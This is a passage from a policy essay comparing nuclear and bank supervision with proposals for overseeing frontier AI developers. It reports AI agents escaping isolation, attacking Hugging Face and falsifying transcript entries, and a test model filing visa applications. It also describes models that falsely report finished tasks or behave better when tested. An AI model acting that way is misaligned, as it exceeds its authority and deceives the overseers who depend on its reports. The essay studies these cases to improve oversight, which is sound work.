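| Green | Very low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

Plants in Column 1 receive only the standard "baseline" inspection. In Column 2, inspectors also check how the plant corrected the problem. In Column 3, they examine the problem more broadly and judge for themselves whether a poor safety culture contributed. Two or more Yellow results can also put a plant in Column 4. A plant in Column 5 must shut down.

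An NRC official has less room than a bank examiner to avoid a confrontation by giving a kinder grade, because the NRC's response follows from a risk estimate that other staff can check. The rules also make it easier for plants to predict the consequences. But the process works best for equipment failures that analysts can model. They can estimate how much a broken pump adds to the chance of an accident, but have much more difficulty doing the same for a control room where people have stopped asking questions.

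The rules also left some discretion in place. Regions differed in how many Green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but NRC staff still considered the "more than minor" test open to subjective interpretation, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Between 2015 and 2020, Green findings that inspectors discovered fell much more sharply than those that equipment malfunctions revealed. Changes in how inspectors applied the test probably explain part of the difference, and the pandemic also reduced inspections in 2020.

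In January 2026 the commissioners decided that a White finding would no longer move a plant to another column if the plant had discovered the problem itself, although inspectors still check the repair. The change rewards candour, and officials can easily deliver the reward because it follows from a rule. Staff estimated that about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024 might have qualified. They also warned that the change could hide a decline in performance and lead to arguments over who found a problem first.

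### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had resident inspectors and a good record under the new process. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of its reactor vessel found a cavity in the steel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of metal. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

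The NRC's Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force, which examined the agency's part in the failure, concluded later that year that the damage had been preventable. The owner had not given safety problems enough attention. The NRC and the industry had known for years that boric acid could corrode steel but had not followed up adequately. The NRC had also failed to combine what it already knew about the plant.

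Several warning signs had been visible. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers in the reactor building, and rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors. Inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not connect them with damage to the vessel. Water leakage from the cooling system had risen, but it stayed well below the legal limit and so triggered no response.

Davis-Besse counts more against supervisory judgment than Millstone does, because at Millstone the inspector had recognized the danger. A 2004 GAO review found that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse's owner a good performer and so inspected less and asked fewer questions. Returning to subjective grades would probably not have helped, since the same reputation would have raised them. Daily access lets inspectors see warning signs, but they also need to know what those signs could mean and have a reason to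 pursue them at a plant they trust.

The NRC could also have acted sooner. After cracked nozzles turned up at similar plants in 2001, its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The agency then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Like the officials at Millstone, it had doubts but found a shutdown hard to justify without proof of damage.

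### Labels for safety culture

The Reactor Oversight Process comes closest to judging unmeasured effort through its "cross-cutting" labels. When inspectors record a finding, they may label the kind of weakness behind it. The labels cover human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. Until 2026, inspectors chose from 23 labels within these three areas.

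A single label has little effect, because since 2015 a plant has needed six findings with the same label in 12 months to reach a "theme", up from four. Also since 2015, the NRC has counted findings across whole areas. It formally raises a cross-cutting issue only if the same theme lasts three consecutive assessments. Over the following decade or so, plants reached a theme 18 times, but the NRC raised only two issues. Under the old threshold there would have been 89 themes, half of them lasting a single assessment.

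NRC staff took the small number of issues as evidence that plants corrected their weaknesses without further intervention. Some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high. The counts alone don't show which view is right. A 2020 NRC review found that plants that reached a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor (an event or equipment failure that raises the risk of core damage) within the next year. The review does not show that the labels themselves made the difference, since a plant with many findings is more likely to reach a theme and may also be more likely to decline. Still, it suggests that small findings can reveal trouble before a serious finding does.

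*Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045) proposed replacing the 23 labels with the three broad areas, and the commissioners approved this in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Inspectors often found that several labels fitted the same event, and they spent time debating the choice with colleagues and the plant. Staff also noted that plants had reached area-wide themes 12 times and specific ones 6 times, and considered the broader measure a stronger indicator. That inference is weak because a larger category naturally collects more findings, and reaching a theme more often is little evidence that the theme is correct.

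With three areas, inspectors will probably agree more often, but they will tell a plant less about what to fix. The commissioners also told staff to reconsider the threshold for a theme or propose another objective test. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* supported the simpler labels but argued that extensive changes are acceptable only if the NRC can still detect declining performance.

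### Ninety of 95 reactors

Nuclear Engineering International reported that, for 2025, the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors it oversees in the top performance category and the other five in the second. Either US reactors are now uniformly well run, or the categories no longer separate good plants from mediocre ones.

There is good evidence that performance has improved. Annual accident precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, automatic and manual emergency shutdowns have averaged about half their early level, despite a slight recent increase. A lenient inspector can't easily change either figure. Findings worse than Green have also fallen, by about 70%, but this is weaker evidence because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds. Staff attribute much of the fall to plant modifications that made any one equipment failure less dangerous.

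Those modifications improve safety, but they also make the colours less informative about effort. If a plant adds a second backup pump, neglecting the first one adds less risk, so the same careless maintenance may receive a Green instead of a White.

The process once distinguished more between plants. In its first decade, 20 reactors spent considerable time outside Column 1, the top column, and seven of them spent at least half the decade outside it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). The 2020 review of cross-cutting themes gives a more direct reason to doubt the present grades. If some plants in Column 1 are twice as likely as others to leave it, its single grade hides differences between them. Davis-Besse was also in Column 1. High marks across the industry therefore seem to reflect both good performance and grades that distinguish poorly between plants. The information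 that could distinguish the top plants is mostly in their Green findings.

### Judgment by peers

The industry has its own system for judging performance that the NRC's colour ratings don't cover. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to evaluate one another's plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, compare a plant with the industry's best practice, so they can criticize mediocre work that breaks no rule.

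INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1 to 5, which is confidential but still has consequences. INPO reports its results to the utility's chief executive, and INPO's president has presented plants' grades at private meetings of the industry's chief executives. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, has used the grades in setting premiums.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why this works. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another accident at any plant could destroy public support for every plant, so each had a reason to put pressure on the weakest plants. A chief executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who understood the work. Most utilities were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers, which helped.

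Rees did not think peer pressure was enough without a regulator behind it. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987, after operators were found asleep in the control room, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the utility's leadership to its board, and senior executives left. As of 1997, the NRC had not ordered any other operating plant to shut down. INPO also shares some of the NRC's blind spots, since its reviews did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse.

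AI developers might likewise fear that one company's accident would bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete directly for customers and staff, so they have more reason than utilities had to hide their methods from visiting peers.

### Fewer hours, the same residents

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. A 2024 law had required the agency to make its inspections more efficient, and a 2025 executive order had directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The table shows the staff's estimates of yearly baseline inspection hours at a typical site before and after the proposed changes, including some reductions that had begun in July 2025.

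| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors. The commissioners changed the staff's proposal before adopting it, though the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the total cut as 38%. Staff had wanted specialist engineers to inspect each plant for 175 hours every year. The commissioners made this inspection every three years instead, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) for the March decision. That lowers the yearly average to about 58 hours, from 280 before, and would by itself bring the total cut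 to about 44%. The commissioners offset part of this by keeping a team inspection of how plants find and fix problems, which staff had wanted to drop. The team will have two fewer members and visit every three years instead of every two.

The main argument for the cuts is that plant performance has improved. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000, while precursors and shutdowns had fallen far more. Staff also found that some procedures overlapped or rarely led to findings. In ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings about how plants handled their own problems. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team inspection. Residents and other inspectors were more likely to find serious weaknesses through their daily work. If that pattern holds, keeping the residents and shrinking the visiting teams is a sensible way to save hours. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes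 would let the agency and the industry focus on "what matters most today" (NRC, 2026).

This argument is weakened by the fact that findings are an imperfect measure of an inspection's value. Staff compared procedures partly by how many findings each produced per hour, although they acknowledged that inspections can be useful without producing any. A plant may keep its emergency plans in order because it expects an inspector to check them, so an effective inspection may produce no findings. The NRC risks creating a multitask problem for its own inspectors if it moves hours toward work that produces countable results.

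*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) made a similar argument about engineering inspections. Inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most findings are Green, and the inspections' value appears only when an accident begins and the equipment has to work. Recent inspections had found inadequate maintenance and poor testing that could have made plants less safe. Marzano supported most of the cuts but wanted to keep engineering inspections annual.

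The commissioners also made it harder to record a Green finding. Inspectors will generally need to show that a mistake had an "actual impact", for example that it left safety equipment unable to work. If it only reduced the margin of safety, they will treat it as minor. Plants must still correct minor violations, and the new test should make inspectors more consistent. But the NRC identifies cross-cutting themes from Green findings, so having fewer of them means fewer chances to notice a pattern. The head of the NRC's Midwestern region, which covers Davis-Besse, did not concur with the staff's proposal, and staff recorded a formal objection to the new test.

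The NRC's own staff also noted that without large teams that study a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults or notice a decline later. The proposal also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem that inspectors missed at Davis-Besse. Staff based this reduction on inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance. Two decades of better maintenance may justify it, but people easily forget the value of such a check after years without an incident.

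Residents will have to make up for some of the lost specialist work. Their baseline duties shrink by 232 hours a year, and NRC staff expect them to spend part of the freed time helping with engineering, security and emergency inspections. Marzano worried that this would overextend them, and the commissioners ordered extra training. Marzano also warned that the NRC would rely more on plants to find their own faults, and the commissioners told staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO after 2028. Further cuts may get less scrutiny, because staff can now make most changes without a vote, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* explains.

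Staff plan to assess the results by December 2028, which will be difficult because the NRC is reducing inspections and recording fewer small findings at the same time. A fall in Green findings could mean that plants improved, that inspectors missed more, or only that the definition changed. The NRC could have learned more by first introducing the cuts at a random half of the plants and comparing the two groups' precursors and equipment failures. However, serious events are now so rare that even this might not have revealed a gradual decline in safety.

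## Which AI authorities could exercise such judgment today?

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors can examine a firm's internal operations and impose consequences for what they find. As of December 2026, no AI authority can do both as freely. The European Union's AI Office comes closest, because it can demand documents, test models and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but has little power over a weak plan. The British and US federal officials who test frontier models need developers' consent.

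Several proposals would go much further. They differ on whom to supervise, how closely, and whether the supervisor has to be a public official.

### Permission to train

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would allow supervision only where nothing else would work, the goal justifies the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. It argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so strict rules could burden developers without making anyone safer. Supervisors could instead watch developers, build expertise, and demand more of them if evidence of danger appeared.

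The first condition is hard to meet because it requires showing that liability, disclosure rules and outside audits would all fall short, and governments have barely tried these on frontier developers. The third condition depends on whether officials could recognize good safety work.

Under the plan Wills outlines, a legislature would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. At first, supervisors might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They would also learn about models a company uses only internally.

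A developer that denied its supervisors access would lose its permission to train. But withdrawing a licence from a company whose models millions of people rely on would be so disruptive that delays and required changes would probably matter more.

### A team for each developer

A more intensive form of supervision would assign a dedicated team of supervisors to each leading developer, as the New York Fed does for the largest banks. Developers run most of their safety evaluations around releases, but a model could cause harm earlier, while the company is using it for its own research. For example, it might weaken its successor's safety training or copy itself out of the company's control. Supervisors who arrived only when a product was ready would be too late to prevent such harm. A permanent team could also learn how the company works and notice when its practices change.

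The team would start with the developer's risk management process and look deeper where it seemed weak. It might rerun an evaluation that gave a surprising result, or read logs of a model's actions and written reasoning. The logs would help with the anomaly that engineers closed too quickly, because the team could compare what the model did with the explanation the engineers accepted.

Dedicated teams are expensive, but only about three to six US companies work at the frontier. By comparison, the US has 54 nuclear power plants, and eight banking groups receive the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision. Developers could pay fees to fund their supervisors, as banks often do. If many more companies reached dangerous capabilities, supervisors would probably have to reserve dedicated teams for the largest.

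These teams would not need offices inside the companies, because much of an AI developer's work leaves records that a supervisor can read from elsewhere. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, has to be at the plant to see a technician tighten a valve. In banking, the OCC stations examiners at large banks, while British supervisors generally work from their own offices. The main exception for AI would be tests of a model's internal workings, which supervisors should do on the company's premises so that they never hold a copy of the model that someone could steal.

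### Companies or models?

Wills suggests a computing threshold for deciding who needs supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds soon stop reflecting how dangerous models are. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

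A threshold based on dangerous abilities could do more harm. If a law applied only once a developer had found such an ability, the developer would have a reason not to look. A team that spent three weeks investigating a strange test result might bring its company under regulation, which it could have avoided by ignoring the result.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on advanced AI research. The company's duties could then cover its whole business, including how it protects secrets, screens staff for saboteurs and uses models internally. They compare AI developers with banks, where one failed process can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. This approach suits safety effort that cannot be measured, because careful investigation depends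 more on a company's people and procedures than on any one model.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because they already have ways to treat related companies as one and there are few frontier developers to watch. They have no good answer if small companies become able to build dangerous models cheaply. They also take no position on how strict regulation should be. Their approach would only help a supervisor choose which companies to watch, and it would fit requirements ranging from disclosure rules to nuclear-style inspection.

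### Licensed private overseers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes leaving the judging to private organizations. A government commission would license several, and each developer could choose one or stay out of the system. Its chosen overseer would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them and audit each one every year. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would lose this immunity if the overseer withdrew its certificate.

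The reward would be easy to deliver, because certified developers would receive immunity, much as a bank's insurance premium depends on its grade. Ball would also put few limits on how overseers work. One overseer could hire experienced engineers to read files and question safety teams. But another could rely on automated tests, and a certificate based only on those would again reward measured effort.

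The immunity would not cover harm from a model that the developer itself was running, such as one that escaped during a test, so the developer would still face ordinary lawsuits over such an accident. Certification would reward work to prevent these accidents only if the overseer required that work for immunity from misuse claims. Developers that expected few misuse claims would have little reason to join.

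Overseers would compete for developers, so the most lenient might attract the most business. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke an overseer's licence, a "blunt instrument" that would end the immunity of every developer it had certified, including the careful ones. The threat of revocation would give developers a reason to avoid lax overseers, much as fear of another accident led nuclear utilities to pressure the weakest plants. But the commission might hesitate to punish several developers for one developer's failure, and developers could count on that hesitation.

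A body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, would give developers less choice. FINRA is a private organization that brokers fund, but federal law requires most firms that do securities business with the public to join. Its staff can demand records and testimony, and it can fine, suspend or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. One of those rules requires members to observe "just and equitable principles of trade", so FINRA already judges conduct that cannot be measured.

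An AI version would need a law making membership compulsory and a public agency to oversee it. The US has no such agency for AI. Without one, the largest developers could write the standards for themselves and their smaller competitors.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore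 be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office can also judge whether a developer's work is good enough. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and keep their cybersecurity "adequate". A developer could publish a long safety plan and still fall short of these duties. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

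Article 93 lets the Commission offer something close to the relief that a supervisor might promise a careful developer. Before it orders a measure, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no grounds for further action. The developer can rely on this formal decision more than a bank can rely on an examiner's informal assurance. But the developer gets this relief in return for fixing a problem that officials have already raised. The Act offers no comparable reward to a developer that chooses to do better work than the law requires.

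The AI Office has started by asking for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and puts the number of companies at more than 30.

The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report that officials did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The officials asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. An examiner follows up in this way when a standard report leaves questions unanswered.

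The same case may show the limits of the office's powers, because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act mainly governs models on the EU market, but the OpenAI agent was in a test environment when it broke out. If the Act does not cover such tests, the office has the least power during development, when a dedicated team would be most useful. The office may also learn of problems late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post.

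The office's evidence will also consist mainly of documents and model tests. Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly let officials sit in on a developer's meetings or question its engineers whenever they like. Bank examiners gather much of their soft information in these ways. A confidential channel for whistleblowers may fill some of the gap. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

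### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before releasing it.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But SB 53 does not give the office a general right to demand other information. The attorney general can use subpoenas in an investigation, but supervision is meant to make such formal steps unnecessary.

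SB 53 leaves even less room for judging whether a developer has done enough. The framework it requires has to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, but the developer largely decides how strict to be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer misleads the public, fails to report or doesn't follow its own framework.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to investigate every unexplained test result within a month, while another promises only to respond "as appropriate". If both close the same unexplained result after a day, the first is much easier to sue. A precise promise also becomes another metric that the company can meet with a quick, shallow investigation.

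New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act creates an AI office that can make its own rules and places it inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks and insurers, so the office's staff will work alongside people with long experience of confidential examinations.

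That makes New York the most likely place in the United States for AI supervision resembling bank supervision to develop. But the RAISE Act does not itself give the office a bank examiner's powers. It sets up no system for grading developers' management, and the office cannot suspend a developer's licence because developers do not need one.

Federal law could also end both state systems. A White House proposal for legislation would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's July summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress had not enacted the proposal at that time. As long as a federal override remains possible, developers have less reason to build a relationship with state officials. In the model of repeated promises, this possibility raises the yearly chance that the supervisor's policy ends.

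### Testing by consent

The UK has no equivalent for frontier AI of its experienced bank supervisors. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release. British financial regulators can supervise technology suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical to the financial system. In principle, the Treasury could designate an AI developer that many banks relied on, but the regulators would focus on the stability of those banks rather than safety in general.

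The closest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements under which CAISI evaluates early versions of the three companies' models. Its staff can judge a model's capabilities and security, and perhaps how carefully it was developed. But they cannot penalize a developer for careless work, and a developer that disliked their questions could stop cooperating.

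An executive order in June 2026 expanded voluntary early access to AI models. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

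Officials can still ask a developer to hold back a release, and the developer may agree because it wants government contracts or fears stricter rules. Such a hold could be a powerful consequence for a developer whose safety effort officials judge to be poor, since even a month's delay hurts in such a competitive industry. But the public could not see the criteria behind it, because the administration kept its framework for reviewing models unpublished. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that officials might quietly decide which companies get a head start. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

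Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to game. But the prospect of a hold gives a developer little reason to investigate thoroughly if the developer cannot tell whether doing so would shorten the hold, lengthen it or make no difference. Large companies that discussed the framework with the White House may have a better idea of the effect than smaller ones.

### The White House accord

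On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as an instruction to "police yourselves".

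The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

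An outside auditor with good access could judge unmeasured effort and tell the board when engineers had abandoned an investigation too soon. But the company hires the auditor, and the audit has no deadline. Because the accord is voluntary, the company could legally ignore a critical audit. Any reward for good work would have to come from the company's board, or from customers, insurers and officials who learned of the results.

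The government's AI task force has taken a harder tone. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, its leaders warned companies that "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Deciding whether a company's response was adequate would require the judgment that supervisors exercise. The task force plans an incident reporting system, which could provide some of the information it would need. But it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, in October, and it has only 120 days from then to settle its approach. Companies cannot expect a lasting relationship with the task force because it may finish its work by mid-February.

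Congress could create a permanent authority. Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill in September for an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, far more than the maximum in California or New York. Large penalties would back the board's judgment only if Congress also let it decide whether safety work was adequate. If the board could penalize only late reports and missing documents, developers would have a strong reason to improve their paperwork rather than their safety work.

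The table compares the powers of the existing bodies, including the New York office that starts work under the RAISE Act in January.

| Body | Information | Room to judge adequacy | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Substantial, for systemic risks | Required changes, large fines, restriction or recall |
| California | Set reports; more through a formal investigation | Little; mainly honesty and compliance with the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
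| New York | Set reports; its rules may add more | Little at first | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to share | Can form a view and give advice | None of its own |
| CAISI | What developers agree to share | Can form a view and give advice | None of its own |
| White House task force | What companies report voluntarily | Wide but informal | Political pressure |

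## Could an AI supervisor tell real safety effort from its appearance?

A supervisor with legal access to a developer's files still has to work out what they mean. This is difficult when the developer has good evaluation scores and complete paperwork, because it may have investigated every strange result or only written reports as if it had.

### An imagined examination

In a hypothetical examination, a developer reports that its new model passed every safety evaluation. A team of supervisors, with broader powers than any AI authority has today, asks what happened to ten anomalies that engineers logged during training. The developer replies with a summary stating that engineers traced three anomalies to faults in the test software and fixed them, and closed the other seven as "not reproducible".

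In one of the seven cases, the model abandoned a coding task halfway and reported that it had finished, once in 200 runs. An engineer repeated the task 20 times, saw nothing wrong and closed the ticket. But if the model still does this once in every 200 runs, 20 repetitions will miss it about 90% of the time. The engineer would have needed about 600 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The summary left out the number of repetitions, which is all the supervisors need to see that this closure proves little.

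They then ask for the engineers' messages, test logs and records of computing time. For three of the seven anomalies, the messages show engineers proposing explanations, testing them and dropping some. Each of the other four has only a ticket and a half-page report dated the week after the supervisors' request. The computing records show that engineers ran days of extra tests on two of these four, so those investigations were real but badly documented, although the late reports made them look staged. There is almost no sign of work on the remaining two, including the abandoned coding task.

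In separate interviews, the supervisors ask the engineers what they tried that didn't work. People who did the work can usually describe failed attempts that aren't in the report. One engineer says that a manager took the whole group off the work before they had finished and assigned them to a release, so the supervisors turn their attention from the engineers to the manager.

Access to the model lets the team test the engineers' conclusion. They run the coding task 1,000 times on a saved version from that stage of training, and it falsely reports success six times. The released version never does so in 1,000 runs. If the rate were still six in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false reports would be about 0.2%, so something has changed. Later training may have removed the fault, or the released model may recognize the test and behave better during it. Britain's AI Security Institute is studying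 the second possibility, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). More runs of the same test can't show which explanation is right.

The supervisors also have to check the list itself, because the developer wrote it. They search the training logs independently and find eight anomalies, only four of which are on the developer's list. This suggests that the list covers about half of all the anomalies, so there were probably about 20. The true number may well be higher, since both searches are more likely to find the conspicuous ones.

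The table shows how the evidence might differ between a diligent team and a staged record, and why none of it is conclusive.

| Evidence | Diligent team | Staged record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of notes | Spread over the investigation | Bunched before a deadline or inspection | Busy teams write things up late |
| Dead ends | Failed explanations and remaining doubts | A straight path from problem to solution | An AI model can invent plausible dead ends |
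| Computing records | Extra tests soon after the anomaly | Little beyond the original test | Pointless tests also use computing time |
| Interviews | Staff know more than the report contains | Staff repeat the report | Some careful engineers explain their work badly |
| Effect on plans | Releases sometimes slip | The schedule never moves | Some anomalies are harmless |

The most useful evidence is hard for a careless company to fake, such as a delayed release. Written explanations used to take a fair amount of work to fake too, but a language model can now produce a convincing investigation diary in minutes. Computing time is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If developers learned that supervisors valued it, they could run extra tests overnight without anyone studying the results, and computing time would become another metric that companies could meet without real safety effort.

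Even this well-equipped team would not learn about a decision that two managers made in a corridor, or an anomaly that neither search found. It might also give full credit to engineers who worked hard on the wrong explanation. A fair verdict is that the engineers did real work on eight of the ten anomalies and almost none on the other two, and that the list may omit half the problems.

### What outside reviewers have found

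A real investigation in the summer of 2026 resembled parts of this examination. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

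They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. In at least 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified entries, though only on a small scale. The agents had wrongly expected an automated grader to check their transcripts for signs of cheating. Supervisors should probably expect that people may also make a record look better when they think someone will read it.

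METR's experience shows why one short visit is risky. It revised its report substantially after each return visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check the new set, METR took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. A supervisor could use the same method to check a developer's list of anomalies.

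The investigation covered what the agents did but hardly examined how careful OpenAI had been. The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on in advance left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate.

Yet the report's timeline contains an anomaly that a supervisor would investigate. On July 4, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company began a security investigation, paused some evaluations, and dealt with the weakness that had given agents administrator access. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. Researchers also told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. A supervisor would ask who noticed this at the time, what they thought it meant, and who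 decided that it was safe to restart. The timeline alone can't show whether those decisions were careless, because the danger is much easier to see in hindsight.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. METR said the report noted any other removals that were important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on an online posting of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents.

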